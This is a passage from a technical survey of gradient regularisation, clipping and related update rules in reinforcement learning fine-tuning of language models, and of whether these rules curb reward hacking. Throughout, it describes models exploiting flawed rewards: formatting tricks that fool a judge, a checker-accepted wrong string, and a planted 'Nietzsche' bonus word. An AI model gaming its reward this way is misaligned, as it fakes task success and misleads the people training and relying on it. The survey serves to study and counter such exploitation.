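# Gradient regularisation in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models: stability, learning speed and reward exploitation

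## Reward exploitation and unstable updates in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated responses more likely. Developers use this process to fit models to human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and to improve them at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR).

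Reinforcement learning fine-tuning can fail in two ways. An update can be unstable, meaning that a parameter step abruptly makes the model worse. The model can also learn to score well without doing the task, which is reward exploitation, or "reward hacking" in most papers.

Gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective where its gradient is steep. Researchers first studied it in supervised learning, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposed it as a remedy for reward exploitation. Several related methods also act on the gradient or the update without changing the reward score. Researchers disagree about whether these methods, including gradient regularisation, can reduce exploitation or only make training steadier and delay the exploit.

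### One training step

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

A step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy samples one or more responses, called rollouts, and the scoring procedure gives each rollout a number $R(x,y)$, the proxy reward. The trainer then subtracts a baseline $b(x)$, and what remains is the rollout's advantage. Advantages enter the gradient through a formula known as REINFORCE:

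$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the policy's average proxy reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the response $y$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters along that direction, and a negative one moves them against it. The optimiser then takes a step, in the simplest case $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The process repeats with the next batch.

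Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all responses sum to one for any parameters, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses, and so does its product with the baseline, which is constant for a given prompt. The baseline reduces noise by comparing each reward with what the policy usually earns on that prompt, so a reward of 0.8 counts against a response if the policy usually earns 0.9.

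Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without that network. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

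If a model samples four rollouts for one arithmetic problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 leaves 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 then gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. If all four had received the same reward, every difference from the mean would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the standard deviation as a measure of disagreement, which is largest when the rewards split evenly and zero when they are all the same.

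Dividing by the standard deviation can greatly enlarge a rollout's difference from the mean. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question. If only one of the 64 is right, its difference from the mean is 0.98, and the division raises it to 7.9. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises GRPO for this because questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves get extra weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a small denominator can produce unstable gradients. The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and the division by response length. With one right answer among four, the differences therefore stay at 0.75 and −0.25. Ackermann and colleagues train with Dr. GRPO and make one update per batch, which reduces the algorithm to REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline.

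### Where the score comes from

Trainers want responses with a high true reward, $R^*(x,y)$. They cannot compute it for every rollout, so they train on a proxy. Three kinds of proxy are common.

A learned reward model is a network that predicts which of two responses people prefer. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning the comparison:

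$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R^*(x,y_1) - R^*(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers collect pairs in which annotators chose a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$, and fit the reward model $R_\phi$ by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_w) - R_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

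The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 1, and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin. The loss also depends on which version of the policy generated the responses. The annotated pairs come from the policy before reinforcement learning, and a reward model that is accurate on them can be poor on the responses that the policy generates several hundred steps later. Much of the theory behind gradient regularisation concerns the loss on these later responses.

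A rule-based check is a program that, for example, compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or runs unit tests. Trainers often add a smaller reward for the right format so that the program can find the answer.

The third kind is a language model used as a judge. It takes the problem and the response, sometimes with the correct answer, and returns a score. It can accept correct answers that a fixed rule would reject because of their notation, and it can score qualities such as clarity that no rule captures.

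None of the three is the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the weakness of each: a reward model can favour an authoritative tone, a judge passes on its own biases, and a check of final answers cannot distinguish a derivation from a lucky guess. The literature has several overlapping names for the exploitation of these weaknesses, including reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming. Some authors count only cases where the true reward falls. For a trainer, it is also exploitation when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stagnates, because training is not producing the intended improvement.

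The group of four shows how reward exploitation starts. Suppose the second rollout is wrong but contains odd formatting that the judge mistakes for a correct answer. The rewards are now 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first two rollouts each get an advantage of +1. The update gives the formatting trick the same weight as the correct solution because the REINFORCE formula doesn't include $R^*$. If the policy comes to use the trick every time, all four rewards are 1 and all advantages are zero, so training no longer changes the policy.

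### Two failures with different causes

Updates can be unstable even when the reward is accurate. The gradient describes the objective only near the current parameters, and a step can be too long for that description to hold. In one dimension, let the objective be $J(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, with its maximum at zero and curvature $h$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $(1 - \eta h)$. When $\eta h$ exceeds 2, each step moves $\theta$ further from the maximum, even though the gradient is correct.

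In language model training, instability can also come from a numerical mismatch. Most systems generate rollouts with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same parameters. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two runs that train on mathematics problems and differ only in whether this mismatch is present. After step 280 of the mismatched run, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the matched run kept improving. Both runs used the same reward, so the reward cannot explain the difference.

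The clearest example of reward exploitation without instability comes from a toy experiment. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small transformer on single-digit multiplication, using a checker that accepted both the right product and one particular wrong string on every problem. The model was small enough for them to compute the gradient exactly, without sampling noise. Under plain gradient ascent, its accuracy fell from about 44% to zero, and every response the checker accepted was wrong. The model had already seen a few demonstrations of the wrong string, so it did not have to discover the exploit. With a different optimiser and a small learning rate, the wrong string became barely more likely, which suggests that the update rule can still matter. Runs with larger models can also fail without obvious signs. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's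 account of failed training runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

These cases need different fixes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses the mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities by repeatedly halving the learning rate, down to a preset minimum. This may well rescue a collapsing run, but it doesn't change the reward. If the checker accepts a wrong string, smaller updates still move the model towards that string whenever the gradient points there, though perhaps more slowly. Improving the checker, in turn, does not fix the mismatch in token probabilities.

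Exploitation is also usually harder to detect than instability, which makes the training reward drop. During exploitation the training reward rises, and the distance from the original model, which is usually tracked as well, can stay within its limit throughout. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that neither measurement shows the damage, so it goes unnoticed until someone runs a separate evaluation. Experimenters therefore keep a measure of true reward out of training and use it only to detect when it diverges from the training reward, as in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward exploitation.

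A method that acts on updates could still reduce exploitation if exploits had a recognisable geometry, for example if they sat on unusually steep or narrow peaks of the proxy reward or lay in unusual directions. Ackermann and colleagues claim the first. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim the second in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. If neither holds, restraining the update fixes instability but at best delays exploitation.

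### What the methods restrain

Five quantities come up repeatedly, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The size of the step is how far one update moves the model. In parameters it is the length $\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rVert$. PPO and GRPO look instead at the ratio of new to old probability for each sampled token,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

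and remove the incentive to push it outside a band from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$.

Distance from a reference model is cumulative. A thousand small steps in the same direction can carry the policy a long way from where it began without any of them being large. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the policy's own responses:

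$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so training maximises $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \Vert \pi_{ref})$. The reference $\pi_{ref}$ is normally the model before reinforcement learning. The reward model was trained on the reference model's responses, and the penalty is meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based check removes this concern, so trainers can set $\beta$ to zero. This is reasonable to the extent that the check is equally reliable on every response, but the toy checker above was not.

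With this penalty, the optimal policy is known to be $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Two responses with the same proxy reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so the penalty does not make the wrong one less likely relative to the right one. If the reference model wrote one accepted wrong answer for every nine accepted right ones, so does the optimal policy, for any $\beta$ above zero. Li and colleagues use this optimum, which does not amplify the wrong answers, as their baseline, but actual training may not reach it.

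The gradient norm, $\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert$, is the length of the vector of derivatives and measures how steeply the objective rises at the current parameters. In plain gradient ascent, the length of each step is the learning rate times this norm. Shortening a long step does not change the gradient norm at the point where the step begins, whereas a gradient penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared norm from the objective, pushes the optimiser towards parameters where the objective is less steep.

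Sharpness is how much the objective can worsen under a small change of the parameters. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it by drawing 32 random perturbations $\epsilon_i$ and taking the largest loss of reward:

$$S(\theta) = \max_i \big[J(\theta) - J(\theta + \epsilon_i)\big]$$

In the one-dimensional example, a peak with curvature 100 and a peak with curvature 1 both have zero gradient at the top. Moving 0.1 away from the top lowers the value by 0.5 on the first peak, where the gradient norm becomes 10, and by 0.005 on the second, where it becomes 0.1. Noisy training rarely stays exactly at a peak, so the gradient norm can serve as a rough sign of sharpness even though the two are different.

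To describe the direction of updates to a weight matrix $W$, Deng and colleagues take the accumulated change $\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$ and split it by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components in order of size. The leading $K$ output directions form the columns of a matrix $U$. If $U$ comes from training that they trust, they can restrict a new gradient $G$ to the same directions by projection, $G^{\parallel} = U U^{\top} G$; their own version also weights each direction by its share of the trusted change. They argue that gradient penalties and sharpness-aware methods control the magnitude and smoothness of updates but do not explicitly check their direction, so a small step in a smooth region of the loss can still lead towards the exploit.

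## Limiting the size of each update: clipping, trust regions and curvature estimates

Most fine-tuning runs already use update damping, a rule that shrinks, filters or redirects a parameter update before the optimiser applies it. Trainers adopted nearly all of these rules to keep runs from collapsing. Hardly any of the rules' designers measured reward exploitation, so the only way to judge how most rules affect it is to look at which updates they remove.

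### Clipping the gradient norm

The simplest rule caps the length of the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient for a batch and $c$ is the cap, the optimiser receives

$$g' = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Capping the gradient's length limits the damage one unusual batch can do. With a cap of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so it is unchanged.

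Clipping limits the gradient's length but keeps its direction. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) points out that a clipped gradient can therefore still drive the policy into an unstable region. The limit also applies to the gradient of the whole batch. If one token contributes most of that gradient's length, clipping shrinks the contributions of all the other tokens too, and that one token still determines the direction of the step.

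Gradient clipping is easy to confuse with a gradient penalty because both use the gradient norm. In the earlier example of two peaks, the norm just off the top was 10 on the steep peak and 0.1 on the flat one. Clipping at 1 makes the larger gradient ten times smaller, which slows the policy's climb up the steep peak but doesn't change which peak is better. A gradient penalty is proportional to the squared norm, which is 100 on the steep peak and 0.01 on the flat one, so it can make the flat peak better for a policy that noise keeps slightly off the top.

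### Why a smaller gradient need not mean a smaller step

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, doesn't take steps in proportion to the gradient. For each parameter it keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat q$ of the squared gradient, and it moves the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat q} + \epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steadily 10, then $\hat p$ and $\sqrt{\hat q}$ are both 10 and the step is $\alpha$. If the gradient is steadily 0.1, the step is again $\alpha$. A rule that makes every gradient ten times smaller throughout a run leaves the steps almost unchanged.

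Adam's step depends on how a gradient compares with earlier ones. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and then jumps to 100 for one update. With Adam's common settings (averages that keep 90% and 99.9% of their old value at each step), the parameter moves by only about $3.3\alpha$, compared with its usual $\alpha$. The spike also remains in $\hat q$, so fifty updates later the parameter still moves at only a third of its normal pace. Clipping the spike to 1 prevents both effects.

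Smoother or lower gradient norms don't prove that the parameters moved less. If a method lowers them, its results may still come from something other than smaller updates, such as a changed balance between tokens.

### Trust regions and ratio clipping

The size of a parameter update is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes, because some parameters affect the outputs far more than others. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the change in the policy itself, by maximising the expected advantage while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies within a fixed bound $\delta$.

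Solving that constrained problem at every update takes a lot of computation, and *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls TRPO highly inefficient for this reason. For language models, Melo and colleagues count five extra vectors, each as long as the model's parameter vector, ten iterations that each take about as much computation as a backward pass, and several more forward passes over the batch to choose the step length.

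*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaced the constraint with an objective that needs only ordinary gradients. GRPO uses the same one. For a token with probability ratio $\rho_t$ and advantage $A$, the term in the objective is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With the common choice $\varepsilon = 0.2$, four cases show what this does:

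| | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.3 | Term is 1.2; no gradient | Term is −1.3; gradient lowers the probability |
| Ratio 0.7 | Term is 0.7; gradient raises the probability | Term is −0.8; no gradient |

The clipping rule removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays so that the optimiser can correct the mistake. The rule is meant to prevent the destructive updates that can follow when a trainer takes several steps on the same batch.

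The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping isn't a hard trust region. Clipping stops a token's own gradient from pushing its ratio further outside the band, but it limits neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can still push a clipped token's ratio well outside the band. Clipping also does nothing on the first update after sampling, because the old and new policies are identical and every ratio is 1. Ackermann and colleagues make only one update per batch, so ratio clipping can't explain their results.

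The limit also resets with each batch, because the old policy in the ratio is the one that generated that batch. Clipping of this kind can therefore slow exploitation but does not cap it. Suppose the first token of an exploit has a probability of 0.001, and its ratio reaches 1.2 on every batch without leaving the clipping range. After 35 batches, its probability is 0.59.

*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) finds a further problem with unclipped tokens, whose gradients are proportional to their importance ratios. Among tokens with a positive advantage, those whose probability has already risen therefore get more weight than those that lag behind, which the paper describes as a self-reinforcing loop. The paper focuses on the quality of learning, but the same loop would presumably also reinforce tokens that belong to a rewarded exploit.

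### Clipping whole responses or importance weights

A reward usually applies to a whole response, while PPO and GRPO clip single tokens. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), known as GSPO, moves the clipping to the response. It computes one ratio for all $T$ tokens, their geometric mean:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Taking the root makes the ratios of responses of different lengths comparable. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the plain product is about 21,000, but the geometric mean $s$ is 1.01. GSPO then applies the clipping formula to $s$, so it keeps or drops each response as a whole and gives every token in a kept response the same weight, $s$.

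GSPO addresses the instability of token ratios in long responses, particularly in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a series of tasks, uses GSPO at every stage because noise in token ratios can accumulate over long trajectories and make gradients unstable. GMPO, a closely related method described in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), keeps the token ratios but combines them using a geometric mean, so that one extreme ratio has less effect.

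GSPO's benefit may come only from dropping responses that have drifted too far from the current policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared two versions of GSPO by training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics. One version used the response ratio both to clip and to weight the gradient, while the other used it only to clip. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, although this was a single preliminary experiment.

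*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, objects to token clipping for a different reason. Some tokens that the model needed for reasoning tended to have high ratios, and MiniMax updated 16 times on each batch, so clipping kept removing them. Raising the upper limit of the band helped too little. MiniMax wanted to preserve the variety of the model's outputs, which tends to shrink during training, and introduced clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO). CISPO caps the token's weight and keeps its gradient:

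$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\ 1+\varepsilon_{high})\big)\; A\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The operator sg (stop-gradient) makes the optimiser treat the weight as a constant. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses this rule, with no lower limit on the weight, so tokens that have become improbable get very little weight. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also uses it, citing a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best final performance among recent algorithms.

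The difference between the rules is easiest to see on one response. Take four tokens with a positive advantage, of which the first three have a ratio of 1 and the last has a higher one. For comparison, give every rule an upper limit of 1.2, though in practice each has its own setting. The weights on the four tokens' gradients are then:

| Rule | Last ratio is 1.5 | Last ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|
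| No clipping | 1, 1, 1, 1.5 | 1, 1, 1, 3 |
| PPO and GRPO | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| GSPO | 1.11 on each | 0 on each |
| CISPO | 1, 1, 1, 1.2 | 1, 1, 1, 1.2 |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes CISPO's cap as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for hard clipping in general, where tight limits keep training stable but slow down learning and exploration, and loose limits let noisy updates through.

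Several newer rules make the clipping cutoff gradual or change where it applies. Soft adaptive policy optimisation (SAPO), which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) covers, gradually reduces a token's gradient. It can do this faster for updates with a negative advantage, because making one token less likely spreads probability over many irrelevant ones. *HISPO* (2026) argues that GSPO wrongly treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, and proposes ratios for segments of a response. One of the baselines in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses separate ratios to correct for the age of the rollouts and to determine what to clip. The clipping ratio compares the current policy with a snapshot that the trainer refreshes on a separate schedule.

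The published arguments for GSPO and CISPO concern stability, efficiency and performance, and the original work on PPO took the reward as given. None of this work tests whether the clipping rule reduces exploitation. CISPO's treatment of rare tokens could plausibly reduce exploitation or increase it. The first tokens of a newly found exploit are also rare and quickly becoming more probable, so a rule that protects useful rare tokens protects those as well.

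### Predicting a harmful step with CAPO

Ratio clipping reacts to changes that have already happened. Curvature-aware policy optimisation (CAPO) instead estimates what a step would do before taking it, and leaves out the tokens responsible for the worst predicted effects. Melo and colleagues developed it after observing that trainers keep training stable by using low learning rates and very large batches, which means generating many more responses than learning might require.

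It makes two predictions for a proposed step $\Delta\theta$:

$$m_H = g^\top \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H \Delta\theta, \qquad m_F = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$$

The first prediction is the expected change in the objective. Its gradient term is the improvement that ordinary training relies on, and a second term uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, to correct for curvature. On the one-dimensional peak with curvature $h$, the sum of the two terms is negative exactly when $\eta h$ exceeds 2, which is also when the steps become unstable. The second prediction, $m_F$, uses the Fisher information matrix $F$ to approximate the KL divergence between the policies before and after the step. It can identify a step that barely changes the objective but greatly changes what the model writes.

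For a model with billions of parameters, neither matrix fits in any computer's memory. CAPO therefore models only the last layer, a weight matrix $W$ that turns the network's final internal vector $z$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It also never builds the matrices, because it needs only their effect along the proposed step. If the step would change $W$ by $\Delta W$, the scores change by $v = \Delta W z$. Let $u$ be a vector with 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus the policy's probabilities. Then $u^\top v$ is approximately the change in the sampled token's log-probability, and

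$$m_F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\big[(u^\top v)^2\big]$$

The curvature term in $m_H$ is similar. For each token, it multiplies half the advantage by the difference between $(u^\top v)^2$ and the variance of the score changes under the policy. Text generation usually samples from fewer than 100 candidate tokens at each position, so most entries are zero, which reduces the computation further.

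For each token in a batch, CAPO calculates the last-layer step that Adam would take on that token alone, and uses this step to calculate the two predictions. It masks the token if $m_H$ lies outside a band around zero or if $m_F$ exceeds a limit. It then updates the full model with the ordinary GRPO objective on the remaining tokens.

CAPO comes with a theorem that the objective cannot get worse if every accepted step has a sufficiently positive $m_H$ and a small enough $m_F$. The experiments don't meet this condition, because they accept steps with $-0.01 < m_H < 0.01$, which includes some that are predicted to lower the objective. The theorem also assumes exact predictions for the whole model, while CAPO uses estimates from one layer. Even a perfect guarantee would not rule out exploitation, because the objective in the theorem is the average proxy reward. A step towards an exploit raises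 that reward and can easily pass both tests.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward for correct answers. The standard setting used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and 1,152 responses per update. The aggressive setting raised the learning rate fivefold and cut the batch to 96 responses. In the aggressive setting, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and plain REINFORCE all learned faster at first, but their accuracy then fell well below that of the original model. CAPO stayed stable in the same setting, in a comparison that used five random seeds per method.

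CAPO needed 30 times fewer responses than standard GRPO on MATH, and 9 times fewer on the average of eight test benchmarks. Much of the thirtyfold gain comes from using a twelfth as many responses per update, since the number of updates fell only by a factor of about 2.5. CAPO's contribution is to keep training from failing in this setting.

CAPO masked few tokens, about 8% at the peak early in training and under 2% for most of the run. It took up only 4 of the 136 seconds in an average training step. The same filter also prevented collapse when Melo and colleagues added it to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE, but only when its prediction was based on Adam's update rule. A version that assumed plain gradient steps, without Adam's rescaling, failed with both.

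Melo and colleagues also tested whether PPO's clipping would have been enough to prevent collapse. They reused each batch two or five times so that the ratios could move away from 1. The usual limit of 0.2 did not prevent collapse. Tighter limits helped but lowered accuracy, and this trade-off got worse with more reuse.

The rank correlation between the prediction $m_F$ and a sampled estimate of the true policy change was moderate, between 0.46 and 0.62 depending on the algorithm and on whether the comparison was by token or by batch. Melo and colleagues argue that CAPO only has to rank large changes above small ones, because a trainer can adjust the threshold to the scale of the estimates. The thresholds do need tuning for each setting, and all the experiments are at an academic scale. They measured accuracy, gradients and stability, but not exploitation.

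### Weighting tokens by confidence with GRPO-SG

CAPO either keeps a token or removes it. Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, keep every token and change its weight. Their method, GRPO-SG, starts from the fact that a token to which the policy gave a low probability tends to produce a large gradient. Other things being equal, the gradient's length grows with $1 - \pi_\theta(y_t)$. They therefore give less weight to tokens that the model was unsure about:

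$$w_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(2\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\ell_t}{9}\right) - 0.25\right],\ 0.9,\ 1.4\right)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the sampled token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. A logit of 0 gives the minimum weight of 0.9, a logit of 18 gives 1.26, and logits above about 26 give the maximum of 1.4. The optimiser treats the weight as a constant, so training can't raise the objective by changing the weights. The weight multiplies the token's probability ratio inside GRPO's usual clipping formula.

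Le and colleagues justify reweighting tokens with an approximation from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat optima. In this approximation, the worst loss within a small radius of the current parameters is roughly the current loss plus the radius times the gradient norm. They conclude that a lower gradient norm means less sharpness and better performance on new problems. This argument only loosely supports their method, because reweighting tokens changes the gradient at the current parameters, much as clipping does, and does not by itself move the policy to a flatter region of the loss.

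The weights also have only a mild effect. $1 - \pi_\theta$ is 18 times larger for a token with probability 0.1 than for one with probability 0.95, and the most extreme weights reduce that ratio to about 12.

The reported gains are nevertheless large in places:

| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO-SG |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 0.75 | 0.91 |
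| Logic puzzles, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Search-based questions, Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8% | 27.3% |
| Search-based questions, Qwen3-4B | 35.2% | 40.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, first training set | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, second training set | 41.2% | 42.3% |

Gradient norms fluctuated less and spiked less often than with GRPO, but training took 5–6% longer. Giving uncertain tokens more weight instead of less led to about the same accuracy as GRPO, which supports the idea that the direction of the weighting matters.

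Smaller gradients are a weaker explanation. When Le and colleagues set the weights between 1.0 and 1.2, so that no token counted for less than under plain GRPO, the 3B model's accuracy on the puzzles was still 0.62. The gain seems to come from the balance between tokens, which would also fit with Adam's insensitivity to the overall scale of the gradient. Performance depends heavily on the constant 9 in the formula. Replacing it with 7 lowered accuracy from 0.63 to 0.46, and with 2 or less the method did slightly worse than GRPO. This sweep used the same puzzles and model that gave the largest absolute puzzle gain among the Qwen models, so tuning may account for part of that gain.

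Le and colleagues measured accuracy, training reward and gradient norms, but they too did not test for exploitation. There is some reason for concern, because GRPO-SG gives more weight to tokens that the policy produces with confidence, and these include the tokens of any exploit it has already learned. The method might make the policy slower to discover new exploits but quicker to consolidate old ones, though no experiment has tested either effect.

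### An early attempt aimed at exploitation

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a proposal on an online forum, targets reward exploitation directly. It is based on the intuition that good writing depends on many tokens together, so producing a few particular tokens more often shouldn't improve the reward dramatically. If it does, those tokens are probably a shortcut, and the policy has found a sharp region, where similar policies earn much less reward.

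GAA modifies PPO by recording the policy's most probable token (the "greedy token") at each position in a rollout, alongside the token the policy actually sampled. It then estimates how many standard deviations better the greedy token is than the average sampled token. If this advantage is unusually large, the update lowers the greedy token's probability, with a penalty that grows as that probability rises. A second coefficient scales the ordinary PPO update between zero and twice its normal strength. It falls to zero when the policy has concentrated its probability on one token, so that training can reverse this.

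The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a reward model for positive sentiment whose scores normally ran from −0.5 to 0.5. The reward model had a deliberate flaw that gave 1.0 to any response containing the word "Nietzsche". Fifty models were trained with ordinary PPO and 50 with GAA. The word appeared in 85% of responses from the PPO models and 26% from the GAA models. The two groups' sentiment scores without the bonus did not differ significantly, so GAA reduced exploitation without a measurable loss on the intended task.

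The training curves are less encouraging. The GAA models stayed below a reward of 0.5 for most of the run but exceeded it near the end, and a reward above 0.5 is possible only with the bonus word. A longer run might have ended with much more exploitation. GAA also took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as ordinary training. Because the author implemented the penalty by changing the objective, Adam's running averages alter the penalty's strength, as noted in a footnote in the proposal.

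In a separate experiment, the author looked for sharpness in the parameters by training ten models with a flawed reward and a sound one, then shifting their weights along the direction of greatest curvature. The two kinds of model behaved alike under small shifts, but under larger ones the objective fell much more steeply in the models that exploited the flawed reward, particularly when only the last layer moved. This is an early observation of the link between sharpness and reward exploitation, on which the case for gradient penalties rests. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the flawed reward gave 1.0 for every repetition of the word, without limit, and a larger reward scale can make an objective steeper even if its shape is the same.

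Readers of the proposal raised two objections that also apply to later methods. One was that the test suited the algorithm, because GAA penalises one token at a time and the planted flaw was a single word. With two bonus words, the penalty might only move the policy from one to the other. The reader who raised this asked for a test with one reward model as the proxy and another as the true reward.

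In the other objection, a commenter suggested that an exploit that is sharp for a weak model could be flat for a strong one, because a strong model can make a mistake while cheating and still recover. The author doubted this, arguing that a model's intelligence does not change the mismatch between the proxy and the true objective. The commenter answered with the example of landing a plane on an aircraft carrier. A pilot with slow reactions will crash after any late mistake, but one who reacts a hundred times faster can correct the mistake and still land. The commenter argued that faster reactions therefore change which policies are fragile, and that a model able to search more widely is also more likely to find one of the few exploits that aren't fragile.

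## Penalising the gradient norm and seeking flat optima

A gradient penalty and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steer training towards parameters around which the reward changes slowly, whereas clipping and token weighting alter the gradient after it is computed.

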